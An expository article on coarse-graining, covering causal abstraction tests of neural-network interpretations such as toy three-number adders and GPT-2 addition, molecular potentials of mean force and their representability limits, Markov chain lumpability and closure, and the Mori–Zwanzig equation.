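# Causal abstraction as a test of whether a coarse-grained description of a neural network is faithful

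## What does it mean for a simplified description of a network to be faithful?

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed model and a simple model of the same system. It holds when the simple model correctly predicts how the detailed one behaves after someone changes part of its internals. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) lists weather patterns, brains, batteries and epidemics among the systems that researchers have studied this way. In artificial intelligence, causal abstraction is used to test whether a short description of what a neural network computes matches how the network actually works.

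A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers. The first layer computes a new list, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the input's entries, usually passed through a simple function. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's list, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers a layer computes on a given input are its activations, and the weights are set by training. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation, overwrite any of them, and rerun the rest of the network.

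A network is hard to describe partly because it has so many activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The prompt takes up six tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads), and each layer produces 768 activations per token. Even this simple sum therefore involves 4,608 activations per layer and about 55,000 in all. The activations are also unlabeled, and a single neuron often plays a part in several concepts.

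Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network and still do not understand it. According to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, people want to know whether a model can handle a certain kind of input, whether it treats all groups fairly, and whether it is safe to deploy. Tracing the network's multiplications answers none of these questions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do better by replacing the activations with a short account of the algorithm that the network runs.

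Simplified descriptions of a network are easier to produce than to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task. Each team proposed a mechanism that looked valid, but the two mechanisms contradict each other. Other explanations in the literature seemed plausible at first but turned out to correspond to nothing inside the model.

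### A network that adds three numbers

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that takes three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and always outputs their correct sum. One proposed description of how it works is that it first adds *a* and *b*, then adds *c*.

The description is a small model with five variables: the three inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, an intermediate sum *S*, and an output *O*. Its rules are *S* = *a* + *b* and *O* = *S* + *c*. A set of variables like this, each computed from others by a fixed rule that one can override, is called a structural causal model. Overriding a rule is called an intervention. The simplest kind fixes a variable at a value, for example by replacing *S* = *a* + *b* with *S* = 9 and leaving the rule for *O* alone. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the model ordinarily outputs 6. After this intervention, it outputs 9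 + 3 = 12.

The network is also a structural causal model, since each activation follows a fixed rule and a programmer can overwrite any activation. The same system therefore has two models. The network is the fine-grained model, which the causal abstraction literature also calls the low-level model, and the five-variable description is the coarse-grained, or high-level, model. Physicists use the term "coarse-graining" for replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables.

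Two maps tie the models together. The state map, written τ, assigns each fine-grained state its coarse-grained state. For the adder, it says how to read *S* off the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes it as a translation of the network's states into an algorithm's states. The intervention map, written ω, goes the other way: given the change "set *S* to 9", it says which activations to overwrite and with what. There may be several candidates. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a light bulb, which one can put out by flipping the switch or by removing the bulb. (They define ω in the opposite direction, from fine-grained changes to coarse-grained ones, as do Geiger and colleagues in 2025.)

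A state map τ usually discards information. The fibre of a coarse-grained state is the set of all fine-grained states that τ maps to it. Suppose the description keeps only the sum *S* of the inputs *a* and *b*. The fibre of *S* = 3 contains four input pairs: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 3 and 0. In a trained network, it would contain every pattern of activations that τ maps to *S* = 3.

Forgetting which pair it was does no harm here, because all four lead to the same total. It does do harm with total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that raising the total increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced heart disease. According to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues report, LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite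 effects. The fibre of a given total therefore mixes cases that a doctor needs to distinguish. Adding two quantities together is a good simplification if and only if the outcome depends only on their sum.

### Three claims about the adder

People who call a description faithful may mean that it gives the same outputs as the network, that it gives the same statistics of internal states, or that it responds in the same way when somebody changes those states. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, grades an interpretation by how closely its outputs approximate those of the circuit it abstracts. For Pîslar and colleagues, a faithful account must match the model's behaviour and also reflect how the model internally reaches its answer.

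Three tiny networks, each with one hidden layer between input and output, show how far apart these claims are. All three add perfectly.

| Network | What its hidden units hold | How it forms the output |
|---|---|---|
| Left adder | *a* + *b*; *c* | adds the two units |
| Right adder | *a*; *b* + *c* | adds the two units |
| Decoy adder | *a* + *b*; *a* + *b* + *c*; *c* | copies the middle unit and ignores the others |

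The description "first add *a* and *b*, then add *c*" gives the right output for any network that correctly sums three numbers, even one that adds them in a different order. With digits from 0 to 9 there are only 1,000 possible inputs, but checking them all would not reveal which order the network uses. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps.

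Intervening on the description by setting *S* to 9 makes the output 9 + *c*, whatever *a* and *b* are. Overwriting the left adder's first hidden unit with 9 has the same effect, but no way of fixing the right adder's hidden units does. If the unit that holds *a* is fixed, the output still varies with *b*. If the unit that holds *b* + *c* is fixed, the output varies with *a* but not with *c*. If both are fixed, the output never varies. (Overwriting the inputs *a* and *b* themselves would work, but the description already counts those as separate variables.) So the description predicts all 1,000 of the right adder's outputs but is wrong about how the network computes them.

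Observing a network's activations is not enough to show that a description of it is faithful. The decoy adder, which Geiger and colleagues constructed in 2021, shows why. On any input, the values of its first unit, last unit and output are identical to those the description gives for *S*, *c* and *O*. A probe, which is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity off a network's activations, would find *a* + *b* with perfect accuracy. But if we set the first unit to 9 on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the output stays at 6, because the network does not use the intermediate sum that the unit holds.

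Cruder statistics mislead even more easily. If the three inputs are independent and every digit is equally likely, *b* + *c* in the right adder has the same histogram as *a* + *b*, so anyone who compared only histograms could mistake one for the other. Their correlations with *c* would distinguish them, because only *b* + *c* increases with *c*.

Predicting responses to interventions is the most demanding of the three claims. Changing nothing counts as an intervention, so in the exact version of the theory, a description that gets every response right also gets the outputs and the undisturbed internal states right. But a description can get those right and still mispredict other responses, and not only in toy examples. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, models can be perfectly accurate on ordinary tests and still go wrong when researchers swap internal values between inputs.

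In the GPT-2 experiment, the network had learned to add rather than being wired by hand. Pîslar and colleagues used swaps of this kind to test all three orders of addition against each layer. Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had finished the sum. In between, "*a* and *b* first" fitted better than the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But all three orders fitted only partly. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. If so, there is no single answer to which two numbers it adds first.

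### Simplify and run, or run and simplify

The demand on a faithful description fits into a square. Put the network's starting state in the top left corner and the state it reaches after running in the top right. Below each, put its simplified counterpart. The horizontal arrows stand for running a model and the vertical arrows for simplifying with τ. There are then two routes from the top left to the bottom right. One can run the network and simplify the result, or simplify first and run the description. If both routes always arrive at the same place, the square commutes. Writing *f* for a run of the network and *g* for a run of the description, the condition is

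τ(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(τ(*x*)) for every starting state *x*.

Physicists use the same condition. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld apply it to rows of cells that update in steps according to a fixed rule. Under one such rule, number 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. We can group the cells into pairs, which halves the number to keep track of, and call a pair black if both its cells are. The square then commutes, because running the original row for two steps and then grouping gives the same result as grouping first and running rule 128 for one step on the pairs.

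If we call a pair black when *at least one* of its cells is black, the square no longer commutes. Three neighbouring pairs can then all count as black, but the middle one may become entirely black or entirely white, depending on details that the grouping has erased. The cholesterol example has the same problem. Israeli and Goldenfeld's general requirement is that if fine-grained states look the same after simplification, their outcomes must also look the same. Otherwise the simplified rule would have to give two different outcomes for the same coarse-grained state.

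Causal abstraction adds interventions to the square. The first route uses ω to make the change in the network, runs the network, and simplifies the result with τ. The second makes the change directly in the description and runs that. For "set *S* to 9" on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, both routes end at 12 with the left adder, but with the decoy adder the first ends at 6 and the second at 12. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) summarises the theory in these terms, as state and intervention maps that commute exactly or approximately.

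A commuting square is easy to achieve if there are no restrictions on what the description contains. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, observe that lumping every fine-grained state into a single coarse-grained one always passes. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* acknowledges that a circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, but such an interpretation is useless. Similarly, in the GPT-2 experiment, a description in which the model adds all three numbers at once fitted every layer perfectly but explained nothing.

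It is harder to choose which states and which changes the square has to cover. Physicists mostly start from states that a system can reach by itself and let time pass. If today's temperature and pressure are enough to predict tomorrow's, they can leave out the molecules. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) also requires that interventions on the large-scale variables be enough to control them. It takes computer programs as its model, since the result of the command *c* = *a* + *b* depends on *a* and *b*, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing. Engineers designed the hardware to make that true, but nobody did the same for the intermediate sums of a trained network.

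Causal abstraction therefore includes states that a network would never enter undisturbed, such as one with a 9 where the sum of 1 + 2 should be. Liu and Zhang measure the failure of a square by the largest distance between the two arrival points over a chosen class of states. For the decoy adder, whose outputs never exceed 27, that distance is zero as long as the class contains only states that the network reaches by itself. Adding the states in which someone has overwritten the first hidden unit with a number from 0 to 18 raises the distance to 18.

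## When does a coarse-grained molecular model get equilibrium right?

People who simulate molecules usually hold a coarse-grained model to a weaker standard than causal abstraction. They want it to reproduce a system's equilibrium statistics, meaning the share of time the system spends in each state once it has settled at a fixed temperature. Statistical mechanics gives an exact condition for this, but a model that meets it can still be wrong on questions that seem closely related.

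Researchers coarse-grain molecules to reduce computation. An atomistic simulation computes the force on every atom, moves all the atoms a tiny step forward in time, and repeats. At one femtosecond per step, a microsecond takes a billion steps, and protein folding takes microseconds or longer (Görlich and Zavadlav, 2026, *Mapping Still Matters*). A coarse-grained model replaces groups of atoms with single sites, or beads, so there are fewer forces to compute. The steps can also be longer, because the fastest motions are gone (Jin, Pak and colleagues, 2022, *Bottom-up Coarse-Graining*).

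*Many-Body Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics with the Atomic Cluster Expansion* (Wang, Csanyi and Ortner, 2025) replaces a star-shaped polymer of 73 atoms with one bead at its centre of mass. *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins* (Venturin and Clementi, 2026) represents chignolin, a miniature protein of ten amino acids, with ten beads and drops the side chains and all the surrounding water. In both cases, the state map τ computes the beads' positions from the atoms' positions. The fibre of a bead arrangement is the set of all arrangements of the atoms, including those in any discarded water, that τ maps to it.

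### The potential of mean force

Let *r* be an arrangement of all the atoms and *u*(*r*) its energy. At equilibrium at temperature *T*, the probability of *r* is proportional to its Boltzmann weight, e^(−*u*(*r*)/*kT*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Lower-energy arrangements are more likely, by a factor that shrinks as *T* rises. A simulation of the beads follows the same law, but its energy function *W*(*R*) depends only on the bead arrangement *R*, and the modeller has to find the right *W*.

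John (2016), in *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials*, calls a coarse-grained model consistent with the atomistic one if both give every bead arrangement the same probability. In the atomistic system, the probability of *R* is the total probability of its fibre. The condition is therefore

e^(−*W*(*R*)/*kT*) / *Z* = (1/*z*) Σ e^(−*u*(*r*)/*kT*),

where the sum runs over all *r* with τ(*r*) = *R*, and *z* and *Z* are the totals that make each set of probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

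*W*(*R*) = −*kT* ln Σ e^(−*u*(*r*)/*kT*) + constant.

Since atoms can be anywhere in space, the sum is really an integral. The constant shifts all the energies equally, so it doesn't affect the probabilities.

This *W* is the many-body potential of mean force. The name comes from its slope. Suppose that the bead positions *R* and some leftover coordinates *s* together fix every atom. Differentiating the formula for *W* gives

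−∂*W*/∂*R* = average of −∂*u*/∂*R* over the fibre,

where each arrangement counts in proportion to its Boltzmann weight. In words, the force on a bead is the average of the forces it would feel from all the atomic arrangements that the description no longer distinguishes.

With the exact *W*, a coarse-grained model gives the correct average of any quantity that depends only on where the beads are. *W* does not determine how quickly the beads move from one arrangement to another.

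### One microstate against four

A system with five microstates (fully detailed states) shows what *W* leaves out. Suppose coarse-grained state A contains one microstate, with energy 0, and state B contains four, each with energy 1.

At *kT* = 1, the Boltzmann weight of A is 1 and that of B is 4 × e^(−1) = 1.47. The effective energy of B relative to A is therefore −ln(4 × e^(−1)) = 1 − ln 4 = −0.39. Each microstate in B has a higher energy than the one in A, but B has a lower effective energy because it contains four microstates. A two-state model with energies 0 and −0.39 puts the system in B 60% of the time, the same as in the full model.

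Suppose someone uses the same model to compute the system's average energy. The true answer is 0.60 × 1 = 0.60. Treating −0.39 as the energy of B gives 0.60 × (−0.39) = −0.23, which has the wrong sign. This is wrong because *W* is a free energy, meaning an energy minus temperature times entropy. For B, the energy is 1 and the entropy term is *kT* ln 4, and the model stores only the difference between them.

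This is a simple case of the representability problem, in which a coarse-grained model gets one property right, but the usual formula for another property gives a wrong answer when applied to the same model under the same conditions. Here we could avoid the problem by storing B's true energy alongside its effective one. *Representability problems for coarse-grained water potentials* (Johnson, Head-Gordon and Louis) uses the term for a harder problem, in which no single potential of a given simple form can represent several properties at once.

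If we double the temperature, so that *kT* = 2, B's effective energy becomes 1 − 2 ln 4 = −1.77, and the system spends 71% of its time in B. But a model fitted at *kT* = 1 still uses −0.39 for B's effective energy and predicts 55%. This failure of a model outside the conditions it was fitted under is called the transferability problem. The energies of the five microstates are the same at both temperatures, but B's effective energy changes because its entropy term grows with temperature.

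In this example, both problems disappear if we store the energy and the entropy separately. Doing this is much harder for a protein in water. According to Venturin and Clementi, the total atomistic energy varies so much within a single fibre that estimates of its average are extremely noisy, especially when the coarse-grained model discards the water.

### Fitting the potential

Nobody can compute the sum over the fibre for a system of realistic size, and the exact *W* may depend on all the beads at once. Modellers therefore choose a simpler formula, often a sum of terms that each depend on the distance between two beads, and fit it to an atomistic simulation. They can match forces, whole distributions or distances between pairs of beads.

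Force matching takes snapshots from the atomistic simulation and, when beads sit at centres of mass, adds up the forces on the atoms in each bead. It then adjusts the coarse potential to minimise the average squared difference between those totals and the potential's own forces. The totals are noisy because many atomic arrangements share one bead arrangement. But a least-squares fit to noisy data tends towards their average, and the average over a fibre is the mean force, so with enough data and a flexible enough formula the fit converges to *W*. Some difference between the totals and the fitted forces always remains, because the bead positions do not determine the fluctuations within a fibre.

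If the formula is too simple to represent *W*, force matching preserves the mean forces only as well as the formula allows. *Bottom-up Coarse-Graining* cautions that it is not immediately clear whether such a model will reproduce any particular correlation between atoms. A fit that uses only pair interactions draws on correlations among both two and three beads, but is not guaranteed to reproduce either.

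Relative-entropy minimisation compares distributions. If *p*(*R*) is the probability of a bead arrangement in the atomistic system and *P*(*R*) its probability in the coarse-grained model, the quantity to minimise is

Σ *p*(*R*) ln [*p*(*R*)/*P*(*R*)],

apart from a term that the coarse potential cannot affect. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. At the minimum, each adjustable term of the potential has the same average in both models, provided it enters the potential linearly. Suppose, for example, that one term counts the pairs of beads between 4 and 5 ångströms apart. The fitted model then has the right average number of such pairs. Averages of quantities that the formula leaves out can still be wrong.

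Methods that match pair structure try to reproduce the radial distribution function, *g*(*r*), where *r* is now the distance between two beads. It gives the density of beads at that distance from a given bead, relative to the overall density. The obvious first guess for the potential, −*kT* ln *g*(*r*), is accurate only when the beads are far apart on average. John's example is a liquid of hard spheres, which exert no force on each other unless they touch. Because the spheres are packed closely, *g*(*r*) has ripples, and the guess wrongly gives forces between spheres that are not touching. Iterative Boltzmann inversion corrects the guess by repeatedly running the coarse model and comparing its *g*(*r*) with the atomistic one. It raises the potential where there are too many pairs and lowers it where there are too few. If the process converges, it preserves *g*(*r*), but not necessarily the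 arrangement of beads in groups of three.

If the coarse-grained potential can take any form, force matching and relative-entropy minimisation both give the exact potential of mean force. But with an ordinary pair potential they give different approximations, so the choice of method depends partly on which errors are acceptable. *The geometry of generalized force matching in coarse-graining and related information metrics* (2015) sets out the mathematical link between the two methods.

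### Water at 6,000 bar

Water is hard to model with pair potentials because its molecules attract each other most strongly in certain directions, and a single round bead has no direction. Johnson and colleagues fitted one-bead potentials to a detailed water model, using a separate potential at each of many temperatures and densities, from 235 to 310 kelvin and 0.88 to 1.30 grams per cubic centimetre. Each potential accurately reproduced the distances between oxygen atoms, but the standard formulas for pair potentials gave badly wrong values for the pressure and internal energy. Over part of the range, the calculated pressure of the coarse-grained water even fell as its density increased.

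*Adaptive resolution molecular dynamics simulation through coupling to an internal particle reservoir* (Fritsch, Poblete and colleagues, 2011) compares pressures for another common water model. At 300 kelvin, the atomistic water has a pressure of 1 bar, while a one-bead model with the same density and *g*(*r*) has a pressure of about 6,000 bar.

Johnson and colleagues show why a better fit cannot make a one-bead model of this kind match both the structure and the pressure. By Henderson's theorem, at most one pair potential, up to an added constant, produces a given *g*(*r*) at a given temperature and density. So if the potential that matches the structure exactly gives the wrong pressure, any pair potential that corrects the pressure will no longer match the structure. They calculate that, for fluids with forces among three particles, the correction that gives the right energy is, to a first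 approximation, only a third of the one that gives the right structure.

An exact formula derives the compressibility, which measures how easily a liquid can be squeezed, from *g*(*r*) alone, so a model that matches *g*(*r*) should also match the compressibility. The two water studies did get it right, but McCarty, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analytical coarse-graining method which preserves the free energy*, report that the most popular coarse-graining methods generally give the right structure and too high a compressibility. The formula multiplies the deviation of *g*(*r*) from 1 by the square of the distance, so a mismatch in the far tail that is too small to see on a plot can change the result a great deal, which likely explains the error. Modellers often lower the pressure by adding a small linear term to the potential, and Fritsch and colleagues found that this raised the compressibility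 of their water.

The conflict is less severe in some materials. McCarty and colleagues modelled molten polyethylene, a plastic made of long chains, representing each chain as anything from one soft bead to many. Their models agreed with more detailed simulations on structure, pressure and free energy together. They attribute the failures of other methods to neglect of the potential's long, weak tail. Their result is compatible with the one for water, because polymer chains viewed from a distance are much closer to round than water molecules are. They chose one parameter to match the pressure in the detailed simulations, so the agreement on pressure is partly built in. The potential energy in their coarse-grained model is also still a free energy. *No free lunch for effective potentials* (2010) lists as an open question how well anyone can predict the size of a representability problem before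 measuring it.

### Machine-learned models

Neural networks and other flexible formulas can describe forces that depend on many beads at once, which removes one source of these errors. Wang and colleagues compared versions of their polymer model with interactions among up to two, three and four beads. The version that went up to four agreed best with the atomistic *g*(*r*). But a flexible formula only brings the model closer to *W*, which is a free energy and still changes with temperature.

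Venturin and Clementi tested how much this matters for chignolin. They ran 250 microseconds of atomistic simulation, divided equally among five temperatures, and trained one neural network on forces at 320 kelvin and another on forces at 380. They trained a third on data from both temperatures, using the atomistic energies as well as the forces. This third network also took temperature as an input, and its design forced its energy and entropy to obey the thermodynamic relation between them. The table gives the free-energy difference between the unfolded and folded protein in kilocalories per mole. A positive number means the protein is more often folded.

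| Temperature | Atomistic simulation | Trained at 320 K only | Trained at 320 K and 380 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.80 ± 0.56 | 2.55 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.30 |
| 320 K | 1.59 ± 0.24 | 2.49 ± 0.48 | 2.13 ± 0.26 |
| 350 K | 1.49 ± 0.48 | 0.70 ± 0.16 | 1.56 ± 0.26 |
| 380 K | 1.41 ± 0.77 | −0.63 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.16 |
| 400 K | 1.02 ± 0.77 | −1.52 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.21 |

At 400 kelvin, the atomistic protein is folded three to four times as often as unfolded, but the network trained at 320 kelvin has it unfolded about seven times as often as folded. In the five-microstate example, the model erred the other way, making the state with more microstates too rare at the higher temperature. Chignolin is different because the beads themselves can take many unfolded shapes, which the simulation counts correctly at any temperature. The network has frozen only the entropy of the discarded water and side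 chains.

The temperature-aware network does much better, including at 300 and 400 kelvin, which lie outside its training range. The protein still seems to unfold too readily in its simulations as the temperature rises. The free-energy difference falls by 2.07 between 300 and 400 kelvin, compared with 0.78 in the atomistic simulation, but the atomistic error bars are too wide to confirm the discrepancy.

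It can also predict the heat capacity, the rate at which the average energy rises with temperature, which a model that stores only *W* cannot do. In the five-microstate example at *kT* = 1, treating *W* as an energy makes the heat capacity almost seven times too small. Venturin and Clementi got accurate values across the whole range only after they adjusted the energy baseline using 250 atomistic snapshots at each additional temperature, so part of that accuracy comes from measuring the atomistic energy at those temperatures.

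None of their networks reproduces the region between the folded and unfolded states well, and the protein passes through this region when it changes shape. The protein spends little time there, so a model can be inaccurate in this region and still have a very low average error, which is what force matching minimises.

Models with similar training scores can also differ in how accurately they reproduce equilibrium. In *Uncertainty Driven Active Learning of Coarse Grained Free Energy Models*, Duschatko, Vandermause and colleagues (2022) trained models on liquid pentane and adapted them to octane, a longer chain molecule. Two kinds of model had similar force errors on octane, but their errors in the balance between the chain's two favoured ranges of end-to-end distance differed by a factor of nearly ten.

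*Scaling Transferable Coarse-graining with Mean Force Matching* (2026) describes a protein model whose training reduces the noise in force matching by holding the beads still while averaging the forces on them. The model reproduces the folded and unfolded states of several proteins that were not in its training data, including some whose sequences have little in common with the training proteins. This experiment tests transfer to different molecules, and a model that succeeds at that may still fail when the temperature changes.

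### What an accurate model is accurate about

Every choice of beads has an exact potential of mean force in principle, but some choices cause problems even for flexible networks. Görlich and Zavadlav represented hexane, a chain of six carbon atoms, by two bonded beads. Their network reproduced the distribution of distances from each bead to its nearest neighbour. But during the simulation, beads swapped bonds, so that half of one molecule became bonded to half of another, an error that checking the nearest distances alone would have missed. The swaps happened because bonded beads can be about as far apart as beads of neighbouring molecules. A larger network only delayed the first swap.

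*An Exploration of Physical and Chemical Representation in Coarse-Grained, Machine-Learned Protein Models* (Pasos-Trejo, Sagresti and Clementi, 2026) compared seven ways of grouping a protein's atoms into beads and found that using more beads did not always make the model more accurate.

A claim that a coarse-grained model is accurate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which observables the model gets right and under what conditions. For the temperature-aware chignolin model, which uses one bead per amino acid, a complete claim would be that it gives the free-energy difference between folded and unfolded protein to within about 0.8 kilocalories per mole from 300 to 400 kelvin. That claim does not cover the barrier between the two states or any other protein.

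## When does a coarse-grained model get change over time right?

A coarse-grained model can have exactly the right equilibrium and still change at the wrong speed. To predict change, the model needs variables that are enough to predict their own future, a property called closure. For systems that jump between a finite number of states, a simple theorem gives the condition under which a model of grouped states predicts the future from the present alone. Groups of atoms rarely meet this condition exactly, so physicists use an equation that shows what the discarded atoms contribute and when a modeller can simplify that contribution.

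### Grouping the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states in steps, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose we group the states and record only which group the system is in. The original chain is lumpable if this record is also a Markov chain wherever the system starts. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell coined the term, according to *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012).

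*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2018) restates the theorem that a Markov chain is lumpable if and only if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. This is the counterpart, for random systems, of Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for a commuting square.

Take a chain with three states and these probabilities:

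| From | To *a* | To *b* | To *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| *c* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If we group *a* and *b*, the chain is lumpable, because the probability of moving to *c* is 0.2 from either state. The difference in how often *a* and *b* lead to each other doesn't matter. The coarse-grained chain leaves the group with probability 0.2 and returns from *c* with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

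If the row for *b* is changed to 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, the coarse-grained process has memory, although the underlying chain has none. Every visit to the group begins from *c*, which leads to *a* three times as often as to *b*. Just after entry, the system is therefore in *a* with probability 0.75 and in *b* with probability 0.25, and its chance of leaving on the next step is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30. If it stays, the probabilities become 4/7 for *a* and 3/7 for *b*, and the chance of leaving rises to 0.37. After another step in the group it is 0.39, and it keeps rising towards 0.40. Someone who sees only the groups can therefore improve their predictions by counting how long the visit has lasted.

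A memoryless model of the altered chain can still get the equilibrium right. In the long run, the altered chain spends 53% of its time in the group, and its average chance of leaving at each step there is 0.356. A two-state chain that leaves with probability 0.356 and returns with probability 0.4 also spends 53% of its time in the group, and its average visit is the correct length, 2.8 steps. But 36% of the two-state chain's visits end after a single step, compared with 30% in the altered chain, and it also has slightly too many long visits.

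Very large systems can be lumpable if their parts are interchangeable. Rosas and colleagues analyse the Ehrenfest model, in which particles occupy two chambers and, at each step, a randomly chosen particle switches sides. A hundred particles have 2^100 possible arrangements, but we need only the number on the left to predict how that number will change. If it is 60, it falls to 59 with probability 0.6 and rises to 61 with probability 0.4, whichever 60 particles they are. Atay and colleagues derive a general condition from such symmetries. In effect, a chain is lumpable if relabelling its parts can turn any state in a group into any other without changing the transition probabilities.

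### Chains that lump only from some starting points

A Markov chain is weakly lumpable if grouping its states gives another Markov chain for at least one starting distribution, though perhaps not for all. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state example, which we can picture as a machine that tosses a fair coin one step ahead. Its state records the current toss and the next one, and the coarse-grained description shows only the current toss.

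If all four states are equally likely at the start, an observer sees a series of independent fair coin tosses. But the machine violates the condition for lumpability as badly as possible, because one of the two states that show heads is certain to show heads again on the next step and the other is certain to show tails. If we start the machine in "heads now, heads next", the next toss is certain to be heads and each later toss is heads with probability one half, so no fixed set of transition probabilities between heads and tails describes the sequence.

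*Lumpings of Algebraic Markov Chains arise from Subquotients* (2015) gives a sufficient condition for weak lumpability. Under this condition, the starting distribution has to contain the members of each group in certain fixed proportions, but the groups can have any probabilities. In the coin machine, the next toss has to be equally likely to be heads or tails, while the current toss can have any odds.

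If a chain settles into the same steady state from every start, we can test whether it is weakly lumpable by checking only that steady state. *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates* (2018) includes a theorem that if such a chain lumps weakly from some starting distribution, it also does so from the steady state, with the same transition probabilities. The altered three-state chain fails this test because the chances of 0.30 and 0.37 apply to every visit from *c*, however long the chain has been running, so it is not even weakly lumpable.

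### Three kinds of closure

A coarse-grained process with memory can still be self-contained if its own past contains everything needed to predict its future. Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure that allow for this.

A coarse-grained process is informationally closed if knowing the fine-grained history as well as the process's own history doesn't improve predictions of the process's future.

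The other two kinds involve sorting histories into classes by the forecast they give. We can sort both the fine-grained and the coarse-grained histories by what they imply about the coarse-grained future. If the two sets of classes match, the coarse-grained process is causally closed, because every distinction that matters for its future appears in its own history.

Computational closure compares the best predictive model of the fine-grained data with that of the coarse-grained data. We group fine-grained histories that lead to the same forecast of the fine-grained future, and coarse-grained histories that lead to the same forecast of the coarse-grained future. The process is computationally closed if the fine-grained group always determines the coarse-grained one. The best model of the coarse-grained data is then a simplified version of the best model of the fine-grained data.

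| System | Coarse process memoryless? | Informationally and causally closed? | Computationally closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three-state chain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered three-state chain | No | No | No |
| Coin tossed one step ahead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Light that is on for two steps, then off for one | No | Yes | Yes |

Informational and causal closure share a column because Rosas and colleagues prove that they are equivalent. The light has both. We can't predict its next value just from knowing that it is on now, but we can from its last two values, so knowing its internal position in the cycle adds nothing. The coin has neither, because we can predict the next toss from the machine's internal state but not from past tosses.

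The coin is still computationally closed. All its coarse-grained histories give the same forecast, so they form a single class, and any set of fine-grained classes can be merged into one. The altered three-state chain is not computationally closed. Its fine-grained histories form three classes, one for each current state, and merging them can give at most three. Its coarse-grained histories form infinitely many classes, because each length of visit gives a different forecast.

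If the state map uses only the system's present state, causal closure implies computational closure, but the coin example shows that the reverse is false. If the map also uses the past, even the first implication can fail. One counterexample gives a Markov chain's states one step late. Strong lumpings of the fine-grained classes give causally closed processes, but weak lumpings guarantee only computational closure, which can fail when the system is away from its steady state.

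Atay and colleagues define informational closure more strictly, allowing predictions to use only the present coarse-grained state, not the whole history. The light is not closed by their definition. Closure in their sense guarantees a memoryless process, but a memoryless process need not be closed, as the coin again shows.

A causally closed description can still be uninteresting. Rosas and colleagues point out that a part of a system consisting of pure noise is causally closed, because nothing at any level helps to predict the noise. They also caution that causal closure, despite its name, supports claims about interventions only if the fine-grained description leaves nothing out.

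### The Mori–Zwanzig equation

When a coarse-grained description is not closed, one can still work out exactly what it lacks. Gouasmi, Parish and Duraisamy (2016), in *A priori estimation of memory effects in coarse-grained nonlinear systems*, begin with a linear system. With the numbers from their illustration, and with *x* as the variable to keep and *y* as the one to discard, it reads

d*x*/d*t* = −0.8*x* + *y*,
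d*y*/d*t* = *x* − *y*.

Solving the equation for *y* and substituting the result into the equation for *x* gives

d*x*/d*t* = −0.8*x*(*t*) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(*t*−*s*)) *x*(*s*) d*s* + e^(−*t*) *y*(0).

Eliminating *y* required no approximation, but it added two terms to the equation. The integral is a memory of past values of *x*, with recent values weighted most. It appears because *x* influences *y*, which later influences *x*. The last term depends on the initial value of *y*, so it looks like noise to someone who knows only *x*.

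Deleting the memory term can turn growth into decay. If *x* starts at 1 and *y* at 0, *x* reaches 1.57 at time 10 in the full system and is still growing. Without the memory term, *x* decays to 0.0003.

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, named after the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig, does the same for nonlinear systems such as molecules. For a bead with position *R*, velocity *V* and mass *M*, the result often takes the form

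*M* d*V*/d*t* = −∂*W*/∂*R* − ∫₀ᵗ *K*(*s*) *V*(*t*−*s*) d*s* + *F*(*t*).

The drift term, −∂*W*/∂*R*, is the mean force from the potential of mean force *W*. A coarse-grained simulation that uses *W* as an ordinary energy function includes only this term.

The integral accounts for the bead's past motion. A moving bead disturbs the atoms around it, and they take time to settle, so the resistance to its motion now depends on how it moved a moment ago. The memory kernel *K*(*s*) gives how strongly that resistance depends on the bead's velocity a time *s* earlier.

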